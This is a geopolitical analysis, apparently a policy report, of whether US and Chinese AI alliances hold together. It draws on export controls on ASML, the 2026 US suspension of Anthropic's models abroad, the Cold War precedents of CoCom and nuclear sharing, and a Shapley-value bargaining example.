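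The question forces a choice, but only 6.3% of respondents thought the region really had to pick a side, while 55.2% wanted Southeast Asian countries to become more united to resist pressure from both powers. Respondents also trusted the United States slightly more than China (44.0% against 39.8%), so choosing China doesn't imply liking it. In Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, Joanne Lin, who worked on the survey, suggests that the swing could reflect discomfort with unpredictable American trade policy and with how the United States treats its partners. If so, the swing could reverse as quickly as it did the year before.

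The institute also chose people for their positions rather than at random. Singapore's 19-point swing is too large to dismiss as noise, but it may partly reflect who happened to answer. About a fifth of all respondents worked for governments, and even they were not stating official policy.

### Whether a side in one field predicts a side in another

Diplomatic relations predict well which AI initiatives America's closest partners join. All seven countries in the tight group that Fan found in 2024 have signed Pax Silica, if the EU's signature counts for France. Relations predict much less for the countries in between. India joined Pax Silica, Brazil joined WAICO and Mexico joined neither.

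Research ties are a poor guide to Pax Silica membership. In their main results, Gallo and colleagues classify nine countries that have themselves signed the declaration. Only Britain and Germany moved toward the United States alone. Italy, Japan and Israel moved toward both powers, while Australia, India, Singapore and South Korea moved toward China. The bloc model fits the two WAICO countries they classify, Brazil and Russia, better, since both moved toward China.

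Elite opinion in Southeast Asia is little better as a predictor of which AI group a country has joined. It matched in three of five countries, about what chance would produce. Most respondents in the Philippines, Indonesia and Brunei chose the power whose AI group their country had joined, though the majority in Brunei was narrow. In Singapore and Vietnam, most chose the other power.

Trade is the clearest evidence against the idea that countries take one side on everything. Most of America's closest allies have joined its AI group, but they trade with China about as much as they did ten years ago. Someone could defend the bloc model by limiting it to goods with military uses, but they would have to give up the claim that countries that side together on AI also side together on trade and research.

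### Whether countries are moving apart

The newest trade figures show the United States and China still separating. China's share of American imports fell from 9% in 2025 to 7% in the first five months of 2026. The decline may be ending, as the share has risen a little since April, possibly because the US Supreme Court struck down some of President Trump's tariffs.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the gap between trade within geopolitical camps and trade between them widened again in 2025, after two steadier years. It attributes much of the widening to the United States and China themselves, so the finding need not contradict Altman and Bastian, who see little separation beyond the two rivals. When they leave out direct US–China trade and all trade with Russia, they find no shift toward politically closer partners since 2021. They measure political closeness by UN votes, which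 makes their result less reliable than its precision suggests. The WTO also used UN votes to define the camps for an earlier estimate, which found that trade between camps had grown 4–6% more slowly than trade within them, according to Trends MENA.

A supporter of the bloc model can object that most of these data are old. The data on AI papers end in 2021, before the first big American controls on chip exports to China and before ChatGPT. Fan's scores end in 2024 and change gradually by design. The figures on Chinese parts in American imports end in 2024 too. The survey closed in February 2026, five months before WAICO existed.

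The objection is strongest for research. The study by Gallo and colleagues could not show whether the United States and its allies have restricted work with Chinese laboratories since 2021. If they have, Japan or the Netherlands might now belong in a different row of the table. The objection is weaker for trade, where the figures run to mid-2026. Fan and colleagues find that trade takes several years to respond fully when relations change, so the tariff fights of 2025 may not have had their full effect yet. But the trade war between the United States and China began in 2018, and American allies' trade ties have hardly changed since. If they were going to follow the United States away from China, eight years should have been enough for that to show.

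In those eight years, however, the United States mostly restricted its own trade with China and asked its allies for help only with particular technologies, such as chipmaking machines. American officials did not draft their demand that partners choose between the two AI groups until August 2026, so none of these studies can show whether partners will comply.

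## Whether control of chips and models holds partners together

A government that defies the United States on AI risks losing chips, models or spare parts that it can't get anywhere else. This gives it a reason to do what Washington asks, but also a reason to build a substitute or find another supplier, which grows stronger each time Washington cuts somebody off.

Suppose that losing American AI would cost a country 100 units a year, and that a national data centre running open-weight models would reduce the loss to 40. The data centre costs 3 units a year. It is worth building if the chance of a cutoff is more than 5% a year, since 5% of the 60 units it would save is 3. A government that puts the chance at 2% won't build it. If Washington then cuts off another country and the government raises its estimate to 10%, it will build the data centre.

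The country still buys American AI after that, because it is better than the backup. But suppose China offers benefits worth 50 units in return for changing sides. Without the data centre, the country would refuse, because it would lose 100 by switching. With the data centre, it would lose only 40, so it might accept. American control can keep a partner loyal for years while the partner slowly becomes able to leave.

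It is too early to tell whether control of chips and models will hold the AI groups together, but the United States and its allies ran a similar system of controls for more than forty years.

### CoCom and the Siberian pipeline

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up a committee in Paris, known as CoCom, to agree on which goods their companies should not sell to the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, made up of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced the list under its own laws.

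CoCom's members often disagreed. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions that CoCom applied to China, and most other members followed, but the United States kept its own embargo until 1971.

The worst quarrel was over a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American designs under licence, such as France's Alsthom, which made turbine parts to a General Electric design.

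European governments told their companies to ignore Reagan. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to ship compressors for the pipeline, and the US Commerce Department responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology. Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to make its companies deliver. The Europeans also resented that Reagan had barred their factories from selling to the Soviet Union a year after he lifted an embargo on American grain sales there.

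Reagan gave way in November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to work out a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied making any such agreement. The gas reached France in 1984.

The alliance survived this easily. West Germany began to accept new American nuclear missiles in 1983, and in 1984 CoCom agreed on new controls on computers. Open defiance over one technology is therefore weak evidence that a bloc is breaking up. But American companies lost business because of the ban, as customers found other suppliers. The Soviet Union bought pipelaying machines from Komatsu of Japan instead of Caterpillar, even though Japan also belonged to CoCom.

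CoCom closed in 1994, when American technology was at least as far ahead of Russia's as it had been in 1982. By then, its members no longer agreed that Russia was a threat. This suggests that fear of the Soviet Union had done more to hold them together than American control of technology had. If that is right, the future of American-led AI controls depends heavily on whether the Dutch and the French worry about China as much as the Americans do.

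### What Washington wants from ASML

The Dutch government has given way to American pressure over ASML several times. After blocking sales of the company's most advanced machines to China in 2019, it agreed in 2023 to require licences for some older ones. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, writes that the Biden administration "leaned hard" on both the Netherlands and Japan to get such controls. Later in 2023 Washington imposed a licence requirement on two more ASML models. In September 2024 the Dutch government accepted that restriction but took back the power to decide on licences by adding the models to its own list, so that ASML would apply in The Hague.

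These concessions did not settle the matter, because Chinese factories found a way to make AI chips with the machines they could still buy. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with light of a longer wavelength and cannot draw the finest circuits in one pass. Chinese engineers instead expose each wafer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips but works well enough to make Huawei's AI processors. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are probably in use.

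Members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close this gap. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they refused, the Commerce Department could apply American law to foreign machines that contain American technology, much as Reagan did with turbines. The bill also covers repairs, software updates and spare parts for machines already in China.

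Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Critics of the US bill told a Dutch newspaper that it could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Obeying the bill could also be illegal in China. According to IO+, a foreign firm could face severe punishment under decrees Beijing issued this year if it dropped a Chinese customer because of another country's sanctions.

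Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act has hardened over the year. Ministers went to Washington twice to argue against the bill, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after the second visit in June. In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch were focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence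 bill, which Congress almost always passes.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would make China develop competing machines faster. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out anyway. Both have a stake in the argument, because Dassen wants to protect ASML's sales and Moolenaar wants to pass a bill. Moolenaar is probably right that China will try to replace ASML whatever happens, because it has had a strong reason to do so since 2019. But a ban on repairs would give Chinese factories a new reason to take apart and copy the machines they own.

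American policy makes it harder for the Dutch to agree to stop ASML from selling older chipmaking machines to China. Washington is asking ASML to give up those sales while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In 1982 the United States similarly sold grain to the Soviet Union while pressing its European allies not to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

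The Dutch government has leverage in its bargaining with Washington. The United States could hurt ASML badly, because the company makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. But American chip companies need those machines, so a full break would harm both sides. The Dutch have kept every control they had already accepted, and they are not asking to sell China the most advanced machines.

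### The terms on which the EU and the Philippines joined

The European Union watched the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 but did not sign. It joined the following June, after resolving what Yurieva calls internal disagreements with France (*Who moves next in the global AI race?*). European critics worried that membership could limit the EU's freedom to set its own chip and export control policies, while supporters wanted more reliable supplies.

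A few weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a "tech sovereignty" package meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, including American ones. It contains a second Chips Act and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission presented Pax Silica membership as compatible with the package and even helpful to it. That is plausible for minerals, where Europe and the United States both want to depend less on China, but less plausible for cloud computing, where the suppliers Europe wants to depend on less are mostly American.

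The EU signed the declaration on 23 June, while an American order was still keeping Anthropic's two best models out of Europe. If a cutoff made partners leave, that would have been a good moment for the EU to stay out. But signing committed the EU to little, since the declaration is not binding and the EU gave up none of its sovereignty programme.

The Philippines had already signed when it disagreed with Washington over the planned industrial zone at New Clark City. On 18 May Joshua Bingcang, who heads the state agency developing the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippine government had refused both requests. A week later Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said his remarks had been taken out of context. He said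 the aim was to give investors legal certainty. A State Department spokesperson later declined to explain why the two accounts differed.

Whichever account is right, the zone will operate under Philippine law. Washington has not publicly punished the Philippines, which is still in Pax Silica. The project has caused political trouble mainly for the Philippine government, which faces opposition from farmers, left-wing members of Congress and protesters who say it threatens the country's sovereignty.

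The subject is especially sensitive because New Clark City stands on land that once belonged to an American military reservation. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty that would have kept American bases in the country, and American forces left the following year. The two countries kept their defence treaty, and American troops later returned under new agreements, largely because of Chinese pressure in the South China Sea. The Philippines has therefore refused a much larger American request than this one and remained an ally.

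### Nineteen days without Fable

The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a harder test because it gave partners no chance to negotiate. It arrived on the afternoon of 12 June and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. It disabled Fable and Mythos for all customers and restored Fable on 1 July.

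Foreign users lost little in the short run. Fable had been on sale for only a few days, so hardly any European company could have built its business on it, as IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) pointed out at the time. Anthropic's older models and those of its American competitors still worked. Only about 50 organisations had Mythos, the version for finding security flaws.

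Governments lost more than companies did. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in early June the EU negotiated access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The order took that access away almost immediately. A defender without such a tool may miss flaws that an attacker finds, though no public evidence links the interruption to a successful attack. The American government eased the restrictions in stages, and American government bodies and members of Anthropic's programme for securing important software got Mythos back first.

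European politicians reacted as if the loss had been much larger. The centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Jordan Bardella in France, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson was milder, telling Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder reported. Mark Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option".

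IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government used export controls because it had no other legal tool to stop an unsafe model, not because it was targeting Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports this view, as does a White House official's description of export controls as "a last resort". But the cause is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Washington acted because Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. If that is true, the order was partly meant to keep the best models from an ally.

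How worried partners should be depends on why Washington acted. If it was reacting to a fault in one company's safeguards, a foreign government can protect itself by also buying from OpenAI or Google. But a second American supplier gives no protection if Washington wants to decide which allies get the best models.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities, until American officials had reviewed them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations and did not give it to the institute, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra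 before its release.

The British government did not retaliate or complain in public, and said it was working closely with Washington. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal may have been a reward for Britain's patience. The institute's tests are also useful to American companies, which gives Britain some leverage.

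The episode was still awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that he was at the United Nations that week, presenting Britain as one of the "honest brokers" on AI. China has little reason to rely on a laboratory that the United States can easily deprive of models.

Partners also cannot easily estimate the chance of another cutoff. Washington has not published its framework for reviewing new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company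 that does not "cooperate". In the earlier example, the country builds its backup once it thinks the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 5%. After a cutoff, a request to withhold models from an ally and a warning of more to come, many governments could reasonably think the chance is higher than that.

### Sovereign AI programmes

Governments were building alternatives before the June order. Japan and Australia had proposed support for their own AI companies by August 2025, and EU countries adopted a declaration on digital sovereignty that November. Trade threats and disagreements over Ukraine had made officials less willing to depend on Washington. The order therefore strengthened a movement that had other causes, and it is hard to say how much of the later spending would have happened without it.

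Some agencies have already changed suppliers. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also chosen a European supplier. The Anthropic order probably did not cause the French decision, because an intelligence agency is unlikely to pick a new supplier in two weeks. But these changes show that governments will give up an American product for sensitive work when a domestic one is good enough.

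No domestic product is good enough yet to replace the best AI models. Yurieva reports that investment in European data centres could reach €176 billion by 2031, but non-European companies own much of what is being built. Microsoft, for example, is building a very large AI site in Sines, Portugal, with Nscale, a British company. In 2025, European private investors put $6.8 billion into EU AI companies and $6.2 billion into American ones. A data centre on European soil gives a government some legal power over the building, but the government may still need American chips and software to run it.

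Britain has a more modest aim. Asked in the House of Lords about dependence on American companies, Baroness Lloyd said the government wanted to build strength in technologies "that no one else can do without", as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports. The Netherlands already has this kind of strength in ASML. Such technologies would give Britain something to withhold in return, though they would not replace American models.

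The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to divide its purchases, moving more national security data to European systems while most businesses stay with American ones. If so, Washington would lose some of its power to disrupt European governments, but American companies would keep most of their European customers. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht said that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres and chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

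US export controls on strong encryption software in the 1990s show how such a hold can fail. People abroad could soon get equally good software for free, so the controls hurt American companies without keeping encryption from anyone. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes two differences with AI. Companies mostly run their best models themselves and can switch off access, and the models need far more hardware than an encryption program does. American control is therefore likely to last longer than it did with encryption, but each good open-weight model weakens it.

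### Limits that China might impose

China faces much the same choice with its own models, because letting other countries download them wins users but gives China little power over those users. In August, Beijing was weighing restrictions on foreign access, which Reuters linked to a growing tension between sharing models and protecting national security. By early December there was no public sign of such restrictions, and Chinese companies had kept publishing strong models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

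If China did impose limits, existing users would keep the models they had but might not get the next version. That would matter little to a ministry that uses a Chinese model to summarise documents, but a lot to a bank that uses one to find security flaws.

Limits would let China reward loyal partners with early access, but they would also make China look less reliable than it does now. When Xi Jinping launched WAICO in July, he promoted open-weight technology as an alternative to American dominance. Governments that joined partly for that reason would have reason to feel misled.

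Washington would probably gain if Chinese open-weight models stopped improving, because many countries that want a backup for American AI are counting on them. Losing American AI might then leave the country in the earlier example 70 units worse off instead of 40, so it would turn down China's offer of 50.

### How to recognise a defection

None of these partners has left the American camp. They are bargaining from inside it, as Western Europe did in 1982. The Netherlands is resisting a new demand while it enforces the old ones. The EU joined the American group but kept funding alternatives to American technology. The Philippines refused to give up legal control of its land, and Britain waited for Washington to change its position.

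It is harder to say that American chips and models keep these partners aligned with the United States. Britain, the Philippines, the Netherlands and most other EU countries also have defence treaties with the United States, and they might stay for that reason even if good AI were available everywhere. India would be a better test, because it wants American chips but has no American promise to defend it. But Washington has not yet publicly asked India for a sacrifice as large as the one it wants from the Dutch.

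A real defection would mean giving China something important that the United States is withholding, and continuing to do so after Washington had imposed a penalty. Joining WAICO would not be enough. Neither would running a downloaded Chinese model on a government server, because the United States would lose a sale but China would gain hardly any influence. Moving defence or intelligence work onto systems run by Chinese companies would be much more serious, because China could then monitor or interrupt it.

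A partner can also defect quietly, by enforcing controls badly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, although Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom. The companies deceived their governments, and Japan tightened its laws after the sale came to light in 1987. If advanced chips or machine parts kept reaching China through one partner and its government did nothing, that would be better evidence of defection than a signature in Shanghai.

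The MATCH Act may be the next test of the alliance. If Congress passes it, the Dutch government will have at most 240 days to match the American restrictions. It could refuse and tell ASML to keep repairing machines in China. That would repeat what France did with its compressors, and the alliance would probably survive it. Letting ASML ship its most advanced machines to a Chinese factory would be a defection, because no later compromise could undo what China had learned from them.

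## How changes in technology can change alliances

None of these partners has yet had to choose a side after a major change in technology. American AI still runs on chips from Taiwan, whose factories use Dutch machines, and nobody's AI can disarm another country's forces. If either of those facts changed, a loyal government might reconsider its alliance. Under the fixed bloc model, alliances should survive such changes. The closest precedent for testing this is the atomic bomb, because each superpower helped an ally develop it and then stopped.

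### Threat, abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states ally against whichever country threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful one. The United States was richer and stronger than the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet Western Europe and Japan sided with Washington because the Soviet Union was closer, had a huge army in the middle of Europe and seemed more likely to use it. In Walt's account, a state's threat to others depends on its overall power, how near it is, how well equipped it is to attack, and what others think it intends.

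AI may make an economy grow faster, which adds to a state's power. It also reduces the protection of distance, since a hacker in Beijing can reach a Dutch power station as easily as a Taiwanese one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find missile submarines, while others expect countermeasures to work. The paper also points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A government that can't tell what its neighbour's models can do may assume the worst.

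Advances in AI could strengthen or weaken American alliances. If Chinese AI weapons frightened Japan, it would move closer to the United States. But an ally might come to fear the United States itself. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to office, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member. Denmark stayed in NATO, partly because it fears Russia more. It might come to see the United States as the greater threat if an American president had AI that could disable Denmark's defences.

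Walt studied who allies with whom, while Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, examines what allies worry about afterwards. An ally can fear both abandonment, in which its partner fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a war over something it cares little about. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. If Japan promised to help defend Taiwan, Washington would have a stronger reason to stand by Japan, but Japan would be more likely to end up at war over Taiwan.

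Snyder thinks this dilemma is milder in a bipolar world. The United States would have defended Western Europe against the Soviet Union in its own interest, so the Europeans could disagree with Washington without much risk of losing its protection. This helps explain why NATO survived the quarrel over the Siberian pipeline.

Long-range missiles led the United States and its European allies to reconsider their alliance. In the early 1950s, most American bombers needed bases in Britain and other allied countries to reach the Soviet Union. A decade later, the United States could fire missiles from North Dakota, so it needed those bases less. Soviet missiles could also reach American cities, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. The United States kept a large army in West Germany, which made it less likely to abandon its allies because a Soviet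 attack would have killed American soldiers from the first day.

AI could have a similar effect on South Korea. The Carnegie Endowment assessed how much seven alliances help the United States compete with China. It found that South Korea is reluctant to use its power against China and is costly and risky to defend, but that the country's chip industry strengthens the case for the alliance. If very capable AI helped American factories make the same chips, South Korea would have more reason to fear abandonment. It could also worry more about entrapment, because automated weapons leave less time for decisions and a country with American bases might be at war before its cabinet had met.

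AI may make it easier for weaker states to change protectors. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that a new patron with cheap drones and autonomous weapons needs far fewer soldiers and much less equipment to replace a departing one. Mali replaced French troops with Russian mercenaries in 2021–22 without advanced AI, so AI would speed up a kind of switch that already happens. But a quick switch could leave a country badly protected because, according to the paper, AI surveillance will probably help enemies test whether the new patron will keep its promises.

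### Soviet help with China's bomb

China and the Soviet Union signed a defence treaty in 1950. Four years later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to help China develop nuclear energy. *Between Aid and Restriction*, by Shen and Xia, argues from Chinese archives that he did so because he wanted Mao Zedong's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. The two countries signed six nuclear agreements between 1955 and 1958, according to the Wilson Center. The agreements covered uranium mining, a research reactor and training for Chinese students in the Soviet Union. In October 1957 Moscow also promised China a prototype atomic bomb. The following June, a Soviet delegation came to Beijing to explain how to make one, according to the Nuclear Museum.

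Two months later, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. Khrushchev faced the possibility of a nuclear war over a few small islands. Shen and Xia say that the crisis unnerved the Russians and led Khrushchev to take back the promise of a bomb. In Snyder's terms, he feared entrapment.

The Soviet Central Committee (1959) told the Chinese in a letter of 20 June that sending them a bomb could wreck the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests. It also promised that, if war came, Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every socialist country. Moscow therefore expected Mao to rely on Soviet protection instead of a Chinese bomb, just after showing him how readily it could change its mind. By August 1960 the Soviet Union had recalled all its specialists from the Chinese weapons programme. China continued without them and tested a bomb in October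 1964. Less than five years later, Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on the border.

The split had causes besides the broken promise. Mao had objected to Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in 1956 and disliked his search for better relations with Washington. But the broken promise removed one of China's main reasons to put up with Soviet leadership. It came too late to stop China from getting the bomb, because the training and the half-built plants had already given Chinese scientists a foundation.

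### The American break with Britain

Under a secret agreement in 1943, Britain and the United States pooled their efforts to build the atomic bomb, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. In August 1946 the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreement.

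The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 suggested that Soviet science was catching up, which gave the United States a reason to want British help. In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed an agreement that July, and they still exchange nuclear designs and materials under it.

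Both superpowers cut off an ally, and both allies had a bomb about five or six years later. Yet the British-American alliance grew stronger while the Chinese-Soviet one ended. Walt's theory explains the difference quite well. Britain feared the Soviet Union much more than it resented the United States, so it accepted American bombers in 1948 and helped found NATO in 1949, while the cutoff was still in force. China had a long land border with the Soviet Union and came to see it as the greater danger.

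The two cases suggest that orders like the one that cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos will lead partners to build substitutes, but will cause defections only among partners that distrust Washington at least as much as they fear China. Two examples can't establish a rule, though, and the alliances also differed in ideology and in how well their leaders got on.

A government might also conclude from the British case that it should build its own AI to regain access to American technology. That could be harder than it was in 1958, because AI models go out of date much faster than bombs.

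### A worked example of bargaining power

Suppose any group of states with at least 51% of the world's AI capability could set the rules for everyone. Suppose also that the United States has 45%, China has 35%, and all other countries, acting as one bloc, have 20%. Then any two of the three could set the rules together.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to measure bargaining power in such a situation. The three players can join a coalition in six different orders, and a player's Shapley value is the share of those orders in which its arrival turns the coalition into a winning one. Here, the second player to join always does this. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3. The other countries have less than half of the American capability but the same bargaining power.

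Now suppose that the United States and China never combine unless the others join too. If the United States and China arrive first and second, in either order, they don't win until the others arrive. The others are therefore decisive in the two orders where they arrive third and the two where they arrive second, which is four orders out of six, or 2/3. The United States is decisive only in the order others, United States, China, and China only in the order others, China, United States, so each has 1/6.

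| Situation | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two can combine | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The rivals combine only if others join them | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| The same, but the others split into two groups with 10% each | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 for each group |
| The United States reaches 55% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The United States reaches 55% but needs a part that only the others make | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

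If the others split into two equal groups, their total value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the American value more than doubles. This gives Washington a reason to offer them separate deals and China a reason to want them to stay together. If one group then committed itself permanently to the United States, the American side would have 55% and the uncommitted group would lose all its bargaining power.

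Bargaining power can also disappear suddenly. The values in the first two rows stay the same as the American share grows from 45% to 49%, but at 51% the United States no longer needs a partner. A government that relied on other countries seeking its support might see little sign of trouble until its offers stopped mattering.

The example is heavily simplified. Nobody can measure AI capability with a single percentage, and real contests rarely give everything to whoever passes 51%. The example also omits war, nuclear weapons and the disadvantages of being left out, and it assumes that members keep their promises once a coalition forms.

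Another problem is that it treats every order of joining as equally likely, although Japan is much less likely to join China than to join the United States. Snyder notes that a state can get better terms by joining the weaker coalition and making it the stronger one. On that reasoning, the others should lean toward China, which has 35% and needs their 20% more than the United States does. The rich American allies have done the opposite because they care about who threatens them, which the example doesn't include.

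### If a lead made allies dispensable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert forecasts about such systems into three groups. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to defeat everyone else easily and remain dominant.

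In the argument for dominance, AI first takes over most AI research, so each generation of models builds a better one faster. A small lead then grows until nobody can catch up. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and missile defences, and can destroy a rival's ability to hit back. The argument assumes the leader can control its own AI.

A small lead might become a large one. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. That is ten times the normal pace. If one country reaches that pace six months before its rival, it makes what would once have been five years of progress in those six months. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still six months behind on the calendar but five years behind in technology, measured at the old pace. The gap would keep growing if the leader continued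 to accelerate.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that draws on 26 expert interviews, describes eight possible futures. In one, "The New '90s", American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, and other countries are more than a year behind. AI helps attackers more than defenders, so Washington controls it directly and decides who gets access. Allies would still benefit if Washington chose to share, but they would have little to offer in return, which would put them in a similar position to the others in the example once the United States passes 51%.

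The American nuclear monopoly is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would make allies dispensable. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, yet it founded NATO with eleven other countries in April 1949. Bombs alone could not hold territory in Germany, and most American bombers needed foreign bases. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reply that superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, might do all the work of soldiers, engineers and diplomats. That difference would matter only if the United States had enough robots and factories to carry out its AI's plans.

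CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes the related objection that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. Five extra years of software progress does not produce five years' worth of new ships. It is also unclear whether any lead could overcome nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

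The United States may struggle to reassure its partners that it would not abandon or bully them if it took the lead in advanced AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the related question of how the country could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. Breaking a promise could bring far larger gains once the United States has the lead, so a penalty that would deter a president today might look trivial later. The country's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes those who have it.

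The same difficulties apply to promises made to allies. Britain had a written agreement in 1943 and lost its access three years later. Patell and Guest think, however, that restraint is easier to believe if others aren't sure that a decisive lead is possible or would last. An ally that expects to catch up in a few years needs the promise to hold only until then.

### Whether other states would prevent a decisive lead

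Other states might act before the leading state stopped needing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rivals could deter a bid for sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. They could start with spying and cyberattacks on the computers training the model, and strike the data centres if those failed. Each government would hold back from such a bid because it expected the others to attack.

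Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go to war for this reason. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and cyberattacks may not stop a programme. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it would be extremely dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres to stop work that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States has risked nuclear war before, in 1962, to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

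History mostly supports their doubts. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping China's nuclear weapons program. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Neither country attacked, even though China was far weaker then than it is today. Pavel and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities, as evidence that states will take such risks, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

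A forecast of dominance could start a war even if dominance was impossible. In the RAND scenario "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it will fall permanently behind and may threaten Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 when American sanctions were strangling its economy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage advised more aggressive action.

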